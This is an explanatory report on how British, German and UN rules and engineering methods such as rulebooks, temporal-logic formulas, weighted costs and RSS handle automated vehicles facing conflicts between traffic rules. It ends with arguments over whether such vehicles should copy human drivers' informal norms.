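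In their final report of January 2022, the Commissions recommended legislation requiring the transport secretary to publish a safety standard for automated vehicles. Parliament adopted this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets general tests and leaves ministers to answer the three questions when they apply those tests.

### "Safely" and "legally" in the 2024 Act

To authorise a vehicle as self-driving, the transport secretary must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

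The Act therefore doesn't require perfect obedience or set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 100 miles per car each day and commits one infraction every 10,000 miles, or ten a day. Ministers might accept this if all the infractions were brief stops in bus bays, but probably not if they all involved running red lights.

The definition concerns how likely an infraction is, not whether the developer intended it. A car that does 75 mph on every clear motorway will break the 70 mph limit on almost every trip, so it is very unlikely to meet the definition. A car that mounts the kerb to let an ambulance through might do so once in 100,000 miles, which adds very little to its total risk. A rare, deliberate breach could therefore pass this test more easily than a common mistake.

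Authorisation doesn't excuse a vehicle's later infractions. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, the organisation responsible for how it drives, and regulators may sanction that organisation if the vehicle commits an infraction.

### Careful and competent human drivers

The Act requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles and to consider it when assessing whether a vehicle drives safely. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe the aim as safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

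The careful and competent standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Law Commissions also considered asking for vehicles to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or simply safer than the average driver. When the previous government consulted on the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), the consultation on the draft Statement. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one.

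The draft requires automated vehicles to at least match careful and competent drivers. The department rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one that could be measured. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence also warned that people might drive more aggressively around automated vehicles that seemed too cautious.

The department bases the standard on behaviour instead of crash rates. It considered numerical targets, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but early British fleets will be too small to prove that they have met one. The choice affects how informal norms such as slight speeding are treated. An examiner can mark down a car that habitually does 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, much as in a driving test, whereas under a crash target the car could pass as long as it rarely hit anything. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar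 approach for automated lane-keeping, in which the benchmark would be a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The draft has ten principles. Several of them bear on the Commissions' questions, although the department doesn't present them as answers.

| Question from 2018 | Draft principles against | Draft principles that might support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement? | Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Act to avoid or minimise harm; respond safely to emergency services |
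| Exceed the speed limit within tolerances? | Follow traffic laws, explicitly including speed limits | Behave in a way other road users understand |
| Edge through pedestrians? | Be considerate around pedestrians | Behave predictably and signal intentions clearly |

Speeding has the weakest support, because other road users can understand a car that does 30 mph in a 30 mph zone, even if it annoys them. It is less clear whether a car may mount the pavement, because a car that swerves onto it to avoid a child breaks a traffic rule to minimise harm. The Act only requires ministers to have "particular regard" to the principles, so a vehicle that breaks a rule in an emergency need not lose its authorisation.

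The standard leaves room for informal norms where the law has gaps. A careful and competent driver lets another car merge, or inches forward at a junction to show that it is her turn. Software can learn these habits without breaking any rule, and they make its behaviour easier for people to understand, which the draft encourages.

The draft leaves much less room for norms that break rules. Under its tenth principle, any data from human drivers used to judge whether a vehicle is safe should represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who "follow traffic rules". A developer therefore couldn't defend a speeding car by showing that it speeds no more than the cars around it. Since speeding is so common on British 30 mph roads, the principle could exclude a large share of real driving from the comparison.

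Few people follow every rule on every journey, so someone will have to decide whether a driver who once did 32 mph in a 30 mph zone still counts as law-abiding under the principle. The principle covers data used to assess a vehicle but doesn't clearly cover data used to train one. A developer could perhaps train a network on ordinary drivers and then correct its bad habits, as Tesla tried to do with stop signs, provided that the finished vehicle passed the assessment.

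The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the technology trade association techUK supports the careful and competent standard but asks the government to apply the principles flexibly, judging behaviour "proportionately and in context". This could mean overlooking a wheel that touches a white line or accepting a small speed margin, depending largely on the guidance.

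Most of the implementing rules are also unfinished. In September, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described the next consultation as imminent, but techUK later expected it around the turn of the year. The government still aims to implement the whole framework in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

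### Germany's minimal-risk condition

Germany already has rules that allow driverless vehicles in regular service, but only in areas that the authorities have approved. The government proposed these rules in a bill published by the Bundestag in 2021, when no harmonised international rules existed.

Section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, last amended May 2026) requires an automated vehicle to be able to obey traffic rules by itself. The vehicle must also be able to put itself into a minimal-risk condition if continuing the journey "would be possible only by violating road traffic law" (translated). In this condition, it stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.

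A person called the technical supervisor can then help it to continue:

1. The vehicle proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data about the situation.
2. The supervisor assesses the proposal. If the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger road safety, the supervisor must release the vehicle to carry it out.
3. The vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself. The supervisor doesn't steer it remotely.

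The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and not carry it out if it would endanger anyone.

Legality is not listed among the supervisor's conditions for releasing a manoeuvre or the vehicle's grounds for refusing one. This suggests that the supervisor may release a manoeuvre that traffic rules would otherwise forbid, especially since the vehicle has stopped because it found no lawful way to continue. On a narrower reading, the supervisor can only correct the software's errors about what the law allows, for example when it fails to recognise that a police officer is waving traffic across a line. The broader reading fits the wording better, but section 1e does not expressly make a breach lawful when a supervisor has released the manoeuvre.

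The procedure applies only when the vehicle is stuck. A driverless shuttle doing 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone can continue lawfully even if everyone else is doing 60, so no supervisor approval is needed. The German rules therefore don't allow it to exceed the limit to keep up with traffic. They also don't specify how long a vehicle must wait before it counts as stuck. A delivery van may block the lane for only two minutes, but the software may be unable to predict that.

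The vehicle's keeper must store how many manoeuvres were released and when, and the federal vehicle authority can demand this data to monitor safety. A cluster of releases at one address might show that the road markings need changing, or that drivers keep unloading where they shouldn't.

### A broken-down van beside a solid line

A van has broken down on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. Its driver is standing on the pavement, and the recovery truck is 45 minutes away. A driverless car with one passenger arrives behind the van, and the oncoming lane is often clear.

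In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear. A driverless car could therefore go round the van without breaking the law, and the Act's tests of safety and legality don't require it to ask a person first.

The car would still have to recognise that the van has broken down. If the van were the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, a careful and competent driver would wait behind it. The car can look for hazard lights, an empty driver's seat and clear road ahead of the van, but it will sometimes get this wrong. Ministers would have to decide whether it makes this mistake rarely enough.

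If German law forbids crossing the line, with no exception for passing a stationary vehicle, the car can't lawfully continue. It stops behind the van, switches on its hazard lights and proposes to cross the line. The supervisor sees on the video that the van is empty and the oncoming lane is clear, and approves the manoeuvre. The car waits for a gap and drives around the van. The passenger will hardly mind if this takes a minute.

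But if the radio link fails, the car has to stay in its minimal-risk condition, and it becomes a second obstacle. Suppose it is 5 metres long and stops 5 metres behind the van, which is 6 metres long. A human driver who needs 15 metres to pull out and another 15 to pull back in must now drive 46 metres on the wrong side of the road instead of 36. At 20 mph that takes about 5 seconds instead of 4, so everyone behind needs a longer gap in the oncoming traffic. The car's passenger is probably safe, but other people take slightly more risk to get past.

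Bitkom, a German association of digital companies, complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) about a duty to remove a vehicle in a minimal-risk condition from the road immediately. It wants the authorities to interpret this duty practically and consistently with the rules for conventional vehicles. Read strictly, the duty would work badly in the van scene, since the quickest way to clear the road is usually to let the car drive round the van.

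Asking a person each time also costs money. If 1,000 vehicles each needed one two-minute release a day, the fleet would need about 33 hours of supervisors' time daily. For something as common as a stopped van, a written exception like Britain's is cheaper and also lets human drivers know what to expect. Germany's procedure is more useful for situations nobody foresaw.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

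A proposed United Nations regulation would harmonise the approval of automated driving systems. It is separate from UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Under the draft, the system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", almost the same standard as Britain's. According to the Department for Transport's summary, manufacturers would also need a safety management system, an evaluation of their test methods, and a structured safety case with evidence, and would have to monitor and report on the system's performance in service.

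In June 2026 the regulation was still a proposal, and the department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if the UN body adopted it. The regulation's general standard doesn't settle when a vehicle may break a traffic rule, because careful and competent drivers sometimes break rules in an emergency, and the rules differ between countries.

Britain plans to use the UN regulation for type approval, which checks the vehicle's technical safety and the manufacturer's processes. A vehicle would still need British authorisation to show that it can drive safely and legally. In Germany, a UN approval might replace the national operating permit, but the vehicle would still have to meet the technical requirements of section 1e. The same approved car could therefore pass the broken-down van on its own in Britain but have to wait for a supervisor in Germany.

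## Engineering methods for ranking traffic rules

Under Dutch traffic law, drivers must not block a junction and must obey police officers. If an officer signals a driverless car to stop in the middle of a junction, the car breaks the first rule by stopping and the second by driving on. If the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, treats both rules as absolute, it will reject every path it evaluates. Germany's procedure of stopping to ask a supervisor doesn't help, because stopping would break the rule against blocking the junction.

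### Priorities, exceptions and vague terms

Dutch law does settle the officer's case. Its traffic regulations put officers' instructions above signs, and signs above general rules. McLachlan and colleagues single out Henry Prakken's 2017 study of Dutch traffic law as the most notable attempt to put such rules into a form that a computer can apply. Prakken, who works on AI and law, thought that existing logic could handle ranked rules like these well. One method is to write the exceptions into each rule:

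- A car on a public road must keep to the right-hand lane unless an exception applies.
- A motorway traffic jam is an exception.
- An officer's instruction to leave the lane is an exception.

A planner that checks the exceptions first avoids the contradiction, but only if somebody has foreseen and settled the conflict. One article of Dutch traffic law requires drivers who are reversing or pulling out to give way to all other traffic, while the ordinary priority rules may favour those drivers. The legislation didn't rank these rules, so a programmer would have had to guess until 2002, when the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the duty to give way takes precedence.

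The broadest Dutch rule forbids behaviour that endangers or impedes traffic. It overrides the specific rules when following them would be dangerous or obstructive, so nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. Driving more cautiously doesn't guarantee compliance. In 2015, police in California stopped a Google car that was driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its cars at 25 mph for safety, but California forbids driving so slowly that it impedes normal traffic, unless safety or the law requires the low speed.

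Vague terms cause more trouble. A yellow light in the Netherlands means stop, unless the car is so close that stopping isn't "reasonably possible". At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second needs about 39 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and about 23 metres if it brakes twice as hard. Whether a car 30 metres from the line must stop therefore depends on which braking rate the programmer considers reasonable.

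Even a perfect encoding of the law would not capture some driving behaviour that people accept. One of Prakken's examples is passing a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming, even though the law forbids changing lanes there. He argued that the law should guide an automated vehicle's behaviour but not be the only thing that determines it. A developer who agrees has to decide how much weight to give the law relative to other considerations.

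McLachlan and colleagues doubt that a car should reason about law while it drives. The languages that best express legal rules aren't the ones used to run cars, and the calculations could take too long for a split-second decision. They would rather give engineers legal tools at the design stage, so they rewrote British road rules as true-or-false conditions. Some rules need rethinking before anyone encodes them. For example, the Highway Code tells drivers to use all their mirrors effectively, but a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors.

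### A German motorway rule as a formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues expressed German motorway rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, such as "always" or "at some point in the last three seconds". They first collected statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and restated each rule in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. They then defined the facts a computer would need, such as whether two cars share a lane, and combined them into a formula.

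German drivers must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

always (same lane AND other car ahead AND NOT other car began cutting in during the last 3 seconds → safe distance kept)

The arrow means "requires". The condition about cutting in gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap when somebody moves in front of her. "Safe distance" has its own formula:

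safe distance = own speed² ÷ (2 × own braking) − other's speed² ÷ (2 × other's braking) + own speed × reaction time

Maierhofer and colleagues assumed in their tests that the car behind brakes at 10 m/s², the car ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s², and the reaction time is 0.3 seconds. At 108 km/h for both cars, the safe distance is then about 11 metres. It rises to about 36 metres if the car behind has the half-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking assumed earlier for software. The formula is precise, but its result depends mostly on values the statute does not specify.

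Maierhofer and colleagues label these numbers "user-defined". The table gives others from the same list.

| Idea in the rule | Number used in the test |
|---|---|
| Only slightly faster than slow traffic to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| A queue of vehicles | At least three vehicles ahead doing 60 km/h or less |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead doing 10 km/h or less |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the reference speed |
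| Braking abruptly | Harder than 2 m/s² |

Some of these may come from the legal commentary, but others look generous. On a motorway without a speed limit, for example, the test used a reference speed of 132 km/h, so a car doing 80 km/h did not count as impeding anyone.

They checked their formulas against recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit, and about 37% obeyed every rule. The distance figure is probably too high. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need 47 metres at 108 km/h, even with the strong braking assumed in the test, so many of the drivers who passed may still have been too close.

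A developer who used the formulas to select only law-abiding examples for imitation learning would discard nearly two-thirds of these recordings. Most drivers in the remaining recordings would probably be ordinary people who weren't following another vehicle closely at the time.

Other researchers have checked German overtaking rules with a theorem prover, software that verifies mathematical proofs, according to *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021). A proof can show that a program applies a formula correctly, but not that the formula matches what the legislature meant, for example that "slightly" means 20 km/h.

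Coverage of the law is also incomplete. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviewed existing work and found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since formalised rules for German junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

### Rulebooks

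A formula of this kind gives only a yes-or-no result. A car that exceeds the speed limit by 1 km/h for a second fails, and so does one that exceeds it by 50 km/h for ten minutes. When every path breaks some rule, the planner also needs a measure of how serious each path's violations are.

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, proposes a method for ranking traffic rules. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible path a score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above 45, or that number multiplied by the car's greatest speed above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't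 avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as possible.

The rulebook then ranks the rules. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A violates more severely than B, B violates some higher-ranked rule more severely than A. If the rules form a single list from most to least important, the planner compares the paths on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

The ranking can also be partial, leaving some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a regulator could rank only the rules it cares about and leave manufacturers to rank the others. They proved that a manufacturer can add priorities between unranked rules, or add new rules at the bottom, without reversing any preference the regulator has set. A new rule inserted higher up could reverse earlier preferences.

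In one experiment, nuTonomy's planner had to overtake a stationary vehicle. When staying in the lane ranked above leaving enough room, the car squeezed past inside its lane. When leaving enough room ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more space.

In another experiment, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the oncoming lane, where it had slightly more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second ranking protects the company from liability but results in a slightly harder crash.

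### A truck stopped beside a double line

How a car responds to the stopped truck depends heavily on how the rules are ranked. Suppose, using invented figures, that the car can either wait behind the truck for 180 seconds or cross the double line for 4 seconds to pass it. The oncoming lane is clear, so neither choice involves a collision.

| Rule | Waiting | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
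| Don't cross the double line | 0 s | 4 s |
| Don't obstruct traffic | 180 s | 0 s |

Both paths tie on collisions, so the choice depends on the next rule. If that rule is the ban on crossing the line, waiting scores 0 and passing scores 4, so the car waits. If it is the duty not to obstruct traffic, waiting scores 180 and passing scores 0, so the car passes. If the developer leaves the two rules unranked, the rulebook permits either choice.

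The size of the scores makes no difference here. If the rule against crossing the line ranked higher, the car would wait even if the truck stayed all day. If the obstruction rule ranked higher, the car would cross the line to avoid a one-second delay, so it might swerve round someone who has only paused to park.

A developer can avoid both results by changing how the rule scores obstruction. If only the time beyond the first 30 seconds counts, a 20-second stop scores 0, so the car waits on its own side. A 180-second stop scores 150, so the car passes. This seems close to what a sensible driver does, but someone has to choose the 30-second threshold, and the software has to predict how long the truck will stay.

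The zeros in the collision row are a simplification, because passing usually carries a slightly different crash risk from waiting. If the developer scores the exact probability of a collision, a difference of even one in a billion will determine the choice before the planner considers the other two rules. A workable rulebook therefore needs a level of risk below which the planner treats two paths as equally safe.

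Some conflicts between rules can be resolved without ranking. Where the law has an exception for passing stationary vehicles, as in Britain, a developer can write it into the rule about the line, so that passing gets a violation score of 0. Without such an exception, the conflict that Ludwick described remains, and a planner that passes the truck violates one rule to avoid violating another.

### Weights, duties of care and safe distances

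Many planners add the scores together, after multiplying each by a weight that reflects its importance:

total cost = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

The car takes the path with the lowest total. Passing the truck gives a total of 4 times the weight on crossing the line, and waiting gives 180 times the weight on obstruction. The two are equal when a second over the line counts as much as 45 seconds of obstruction. If it counts as much as 60 seconds, the car waits for this truck but would pass one that stays for five minutes. With weights, unlike with a strict ranking, the car's choice therefore depends on the length of the delay.

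The disadvantage is that enough small harms can outweigh a large one. Suppose a developer makes a collision count as much as 10,000 seconds of obstruction, and adds up the delay to every car in the queue. Sixty cars that each wait 180 seconds lose 10,800 seconds, so the planner would choose a collision over delaying them. No developer would want this, but the fault may be hard to spot among dozens of weights. A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions above all other rules prevents it.

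Engineers can set the weights by hand. In 2017, Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and colleagues published a design that builds traffic rules and ethical considerations directly into the planner. Engineers can also estimate the weights from recorded driving by searching for the values that best explain what people did. The recorded drivers then unknowingly set the trade-offs, so if most of them speed, the estimated weight on the speed limit will be low.

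Engineers at Stanford and Ford have studied what they call exceptional driving, which includes situations where a vehicle can't both obey the traffic code and meet its duty of care to everyone around it. They want the developer's solution to be legally defensible, ethically sound in how it treats harm to people, and technically feasible. In the truck example, the developer would focus less on the double line and more on the people whom crossing it might endanger, such as an oncoming cyclist. The developer still makes the choice, but a court could later ask whether the vehicle took reasonable care.

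The driver-assistance company Mobileye originated Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that turns duties of care into calculations. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, from IAM, an automated-vehicle institute in Arizona, lists the five RSS rules. A car must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It should treat right of way as something others give, be cautious where it can't see far, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule, for example, becomes a minimum following distance that depends on speed, response time and braking, much like the German formula.

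RSS can help determine whether there is enough room to pass the truck safely, but not whether avoiding a delay justifies crossing the line. Censi and colleagues wrote that a rulebook with separate rules for collisions that are the car's fault and those that aren't "fully captures" the concept of RSS. That seems too strong, because such a rulebook may capture blame but not RSS's specific duties about distance and visibility.

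RSS also needs numbers, and IAM's project aims to find representative values from recordings of how Americans drive. If the recorded drivers follow each other as closely as many drivers in the German data do, those values could build a common bad habit into the definition of safe driving. Somebody would still have to decide which recorded drivers were careful enough to learn from.

The table compares who decides under each method.

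| Method | What settles a conflict | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities in Dutch law | A legal ranking | Legislators and courts |
| Rulebook | A ranking of scored rules | The developer, or a regulator for the most important rules |
| Weighted costs | The lowest total cost | Engineers, or the drivers whose recordings they use |
| Exceptional driving | The duty of care | The developer, subject to review by a court |
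| RSS | Safety rules and minimum distances, but no general ranking of traffic rules | The model's designers and whoever sets the numbers |

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. This is sensible, but it would be a lot of work for regulators. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, which makes 19,900 pairs. Sorting the rules into a dozen groups, as they suggest, leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank, though some of the hard cases would then be between rules in the same group.

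### Asking people which drive was more reasonable

A developer could also ask the public. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed people pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic situation and asked which was more reasonable. The participants' answers are closer to an injunctive norm than recorded driving is, since they judged someone else's car and had nothing to gain from a faster trip.

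Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test of easy comparisons. Together they made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs of drives. The researchers used these choices to score each drive and treated the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the right answer.

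They then tested a rulebook of 14 rules that experts had ranked without seeing the data. The rulebook could rank all but 118 of the pairs, and 78.9% of its rankings matched the crowd's answer. This was not far below the median participant, who agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

A weighted sum of the same 14 scores, with weights learned from the crowd's choices, was right 79.1% of the time. On this evidence, strict ranking and weighting match people's choices about equally well, even though the weights had the advantage of being fitted to the data. A random forest, a more complicated learned model that is harder to interpret, reached 82.3%.

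But a model can do well on average and still get the most important cases wrong, because crashes appeared in only about 14% of the pairs. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, as did 29 of the 34 people who judged that pair. The weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

The rulebook failed on another pair of drives. In one, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked staying on the correct side higher, so the rulebook favoured the close pass. All 14 people who judged the pair disagreed. The problem is similar to that of the stopped truck, where a strict ranking can forbid a brief, harmless violation however much it would help. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations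 of a higher rule when they are below a threshold learned from data.

The experts ranked the speed limit near the bottom, below leaving enough room for parked cars. Taken literally, their rulebook would let a car speed if that left more space beside a parked car. This conflict will hardly ever arise, but the ranking suggests that these experts didn't consider a rule important just because it was law.

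The study can't settle most disputes over informal norms. Its simulations had no stop signs, traffic lights or bicycles, and the other vehicles never reacted to the car. Helou and colleagues acknowledge that people find it difficult to judge speed from a simulation, so the study provides little evidence about speeding. The driving requirement also excluded people who walk everywhere, although they have as much at stake at a crosswalk as anyone. A larger sample would not fix these problems unless the researchers also changed who could take part and what the simulations showed.

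The crowd's answers revealed missing rules, including one about yielding to people on a crosswalk. Without such a rule or an equivalent reward, nothing specifically directs a planner to yield. This may be why the software trained among copies of itself often failed to stop for waiting pedestrians.

### Newer methods and use on public roads

Writing 200 rules as formulas by hand would take specialists a long time. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) uses a large language model to translate traffic rules from ordinary language into temporal logic. This could speed up the work, but a phrase like "slightly higher speed" gives no number, so the model must either leave a blank for a person to fill or supply a number itself. A number the model supplies may look as official as one from a court decision.

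People who translate traffic rules into formal ones have the same problem. In an experiment published in 2022, two teams independently formalized the same two road rules. The researchers concluded that developers and governments need new ways to reach a shared understanding of what the rules mean. If every company used the same language model, their translations would at least be consistent, but they could all contain the same mistake.

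Translating the rules doesn't rank them either. If a model correctly translates both the ban on crossing the line and the duty not to obstruct traffic, the translations still don't determine what the planner should do about the truck. Researchers who formalised Queensland's overtaking rules, for example, set the priorities between conflicting rules themselves.

Newer work connects formal rules more closely to the planner. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites two methods from 2025. One digitises traffic rules to guide the choice of path, and the other uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a reward, to help a car act in advance to comply with rules. A reward for compliance again needs weights or priorities for cases where the car can't comply with every rule.

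There is little public evidence of these methods controlling cars on ordinary roads. Maierhofer and colleagues applied their formulas to recordings of human drivers, and Helou and colleagues used simulations. IAM's project uses RSS to assess driving, not to steer a car. Rulebooks come closest. Censi and colleagues wrote that nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules for driverless operation in a limited area, but they didn't say whether cars ran that code on public roads, and they said their description didn't necessarily represent the company's products.

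Waymo's cars pass stopped trucks on public streets, so the company has settled this conflict somehow. Its engineers may have ranked the two rules, weighted them, or trained the software on examples of people driving around trucks. The steering data that California's DMV can demand would show only that the car crossed the line, not which method the engineers used.

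## Whether automated vehicles should copy human drivers

A developer can use a rulebook or a set of weights to put a choice into software, but still has to decide how much common driving practice should count.

### Arguments for copying

People who favour copying human drivers usually argue first that it would make automated vehicles more predictable. Research reviewed by Wang and colleagues suggests that drivers who follow informal norms are easier for others to predict. Some crash evidence also supports copying. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite Noah Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall thought the way they stopped, or stayed stopped, at junctions probably contributed. But his figure is for the cars of several years ago, and Waymo's data up to 2025 suggest that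 drivers may now rear-end its cars about as often as they rear-end each other.

The argument from predictability is weak at an empty junction. Wang and colleagues define an interaction as a situation in which the possibility that two road users intend to occupy the same space at about the same time seems to influence their behaviour. At an empty junction, only a driver following the car needs to predict what it will do, and the car can warn that driver by braking early and gently. Predictability matters much more at a busy four-way stop, but a car there can usually do what people expect, such as inching forward when its turn comes, without breaking a rule.

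Traffic flow is a better reason to copy human drivers when a law-abiding car blocks other people. A cautious robotaxi waiting behind an unloading truck can hold up dozens of drivers. Rolling through a stop sign saves only about 2.3 seconds, as estimated earlier for Tesla's feature, and the driver behind has to slow down for the sign anyway. On a freeway, the argument depends on disputed evidence about differences in speed.

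Christian Gerdes and Sarah Thornton argued in 2016 that cars that treat traffic rules as absolute can't coexist with people who don't, and won't win their acceptance. That now looks too strong, because Waymo has built a fleet of nearly 4,000 cars that keep to the speed limit, and people pay to ride in them. However, Waymo has also made its cars more assertive.

Some people would argue that a rolling stop doesn't meaningfully break the rule. Legislators and police know that people drive this way. If neither has objected for decades, perhaps the rule really requires drivers to slow down, look and yield, which is roughly what Feest meant by the "living law". This argument is persuasive for vague rules. "Reasonable safety" in a merge can hardly mean anything except what competent drivers treat as reasonable.

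The argument that common practice changes the law is weak for stop signs, because legislators can already use a yield sign where they want drivers only to slow down and yield. If drivers could treat both signs the same way, there would be little reason to have two. English and American courts also rarely accept that a statute has lapsed because people ignore it. A legislature that prefers the practice can change the rule openly, as Idaho did in 1982 when it allowed cyclists to treat stop signs as yield signs. Idaho still requires motorists to stop, which would be odd if practice had already changed the rule for everybody.

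### Arguments against copying

Suppose a company runs 3,000 robotaxis and each passes 100 stop signs a day. The fleet then passes 300,000 stop signs a day, more than the roughly 180,000 that a person who passes ten a day would pass in fifty years.

If robotaxis that roll through stop signs replace human drivers who would have done the same, the number of rolling stops doesn't rise, but the pattern of mistakes changes. A driver who overlooks a hedge at one corner makes that mistake alone, whereas software that misjudges the corner can repeat the mistake in every car that passes. The company can correct it in all the cars at once, but only after somebody notices it.

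The company also gains from rolling through stop signs. At 2.3 seconds a sign, this fleet saves about 190 hours of driving a day, equivalent to eight extra cars running around the clock. Some of that gain may reach passengers as lower fares, but pedestrians get nothing for the extra risk. Liability reduces the problem, since a company may have to compensate people its cars injure, but it doesn't compensate pedestrians who step back from the kerb because they can't tell whether a car will stop.

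Copying also assumes that people endorse how they drive. A recording of a driver rolling through a stop sign looks the same whether she thinks it is fine or is slightly ashamed of it, so a network trained on the recording can't learn the difference. Drivers' behavior may be better evidence than their stated opinions of how much they value the rule, because saying that everyone should stop fully takes no effort. But their behavior shows how they trade their own time against other people's risk, and the people who bear that risk might make a different trade.

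Besides slowing the drivers behind them, law-abiding cars might also change how people drive by setting an example. A good example probably does little at stop signs, though, since the drivers in the Massey University report copied only bad ones. If people respond to automated cars in the same way, cars that roll through stop signs would lead more people to do the same.

Automated vehicles that speed along with traffic may also affect speed limits over time. American engineers have traditionally set many limits near the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below. A large speeding fleet would help keep that figure high, and the next engineer to survey the road would count the fleet's speed as evidence of what people consider reasonable.

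### Should cars adapt to people, or people to cars?

In 2018 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that the debate had focused too much on making automated cars more human. They wrote that automated cars optimize their driving and follow the rules strictly, while people drive just well enough for their purposes and bend the rules. Automated cars and human drivers also have trouble predicting each other's behavior. Nyholm and Smids concluded that mixed traffic would lead to crashes unless the two driving styles were made more compatible.

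The usual proposal was to make automated cars drive more like people. A consultant to a Dutch government programme, for example, suggested "naughty software" that breaks rules where many people do. Nyholm and Smids added two alternatives. Developers could keep the human driver involved in situations the car handles badly, if an average driver could manage the task. Or governments could make people drive more like automated cars, for example by requiring speed limiters or alcohol locks in ordinary cars.

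Their principle was to avoid, if possible, adapting human or automated driving to immoral or illegal features of the other. They argued that speeding is such a feature because it raises risk well beyond the level society has democratically agreed to. It would therefore be better to slow people down than to speed up automated vehicles.

Automated cars are no longer strict by default, because a network trained on recordings of ordinary drivers bends the rules as those drivers do unless its developer intervenes. The original contrast with human drivers is therefore out of date, but the principle is more useful, because developers now have to choose which human habits to remove.

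The principle also combines a legal test and a moral test, which can give different answers. A driver who mounts the pavement to let an ambulance through may break the law without doing anything immoral. A rolling stop at a junction that really is empty is illegal, but it's hard to say whom it wrongs. To rule it out, Nyholm and Smids need the law to have some moral authority of its own, and their best reason for thinking it does is democratic agreement. That reason is stronger for some signs than for others. Officials seem to have put up some of the most ignored American stop signs just to slow traffic, rather than because they had carefully concluded that every driver must come to a complete stop there.

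They expected people to object that speed limiters restrict freedom, as a Canadian truck driver had argued in court. They replied that nobody has a legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do so. This argument holds only when the limiter uses the correct limit. A limiter that applies a 30 km/h limit on a 50 km/h road takes away a freedom the driver has, and Tesla's trouble with Brussels speed limits shows that such errors are not rare.

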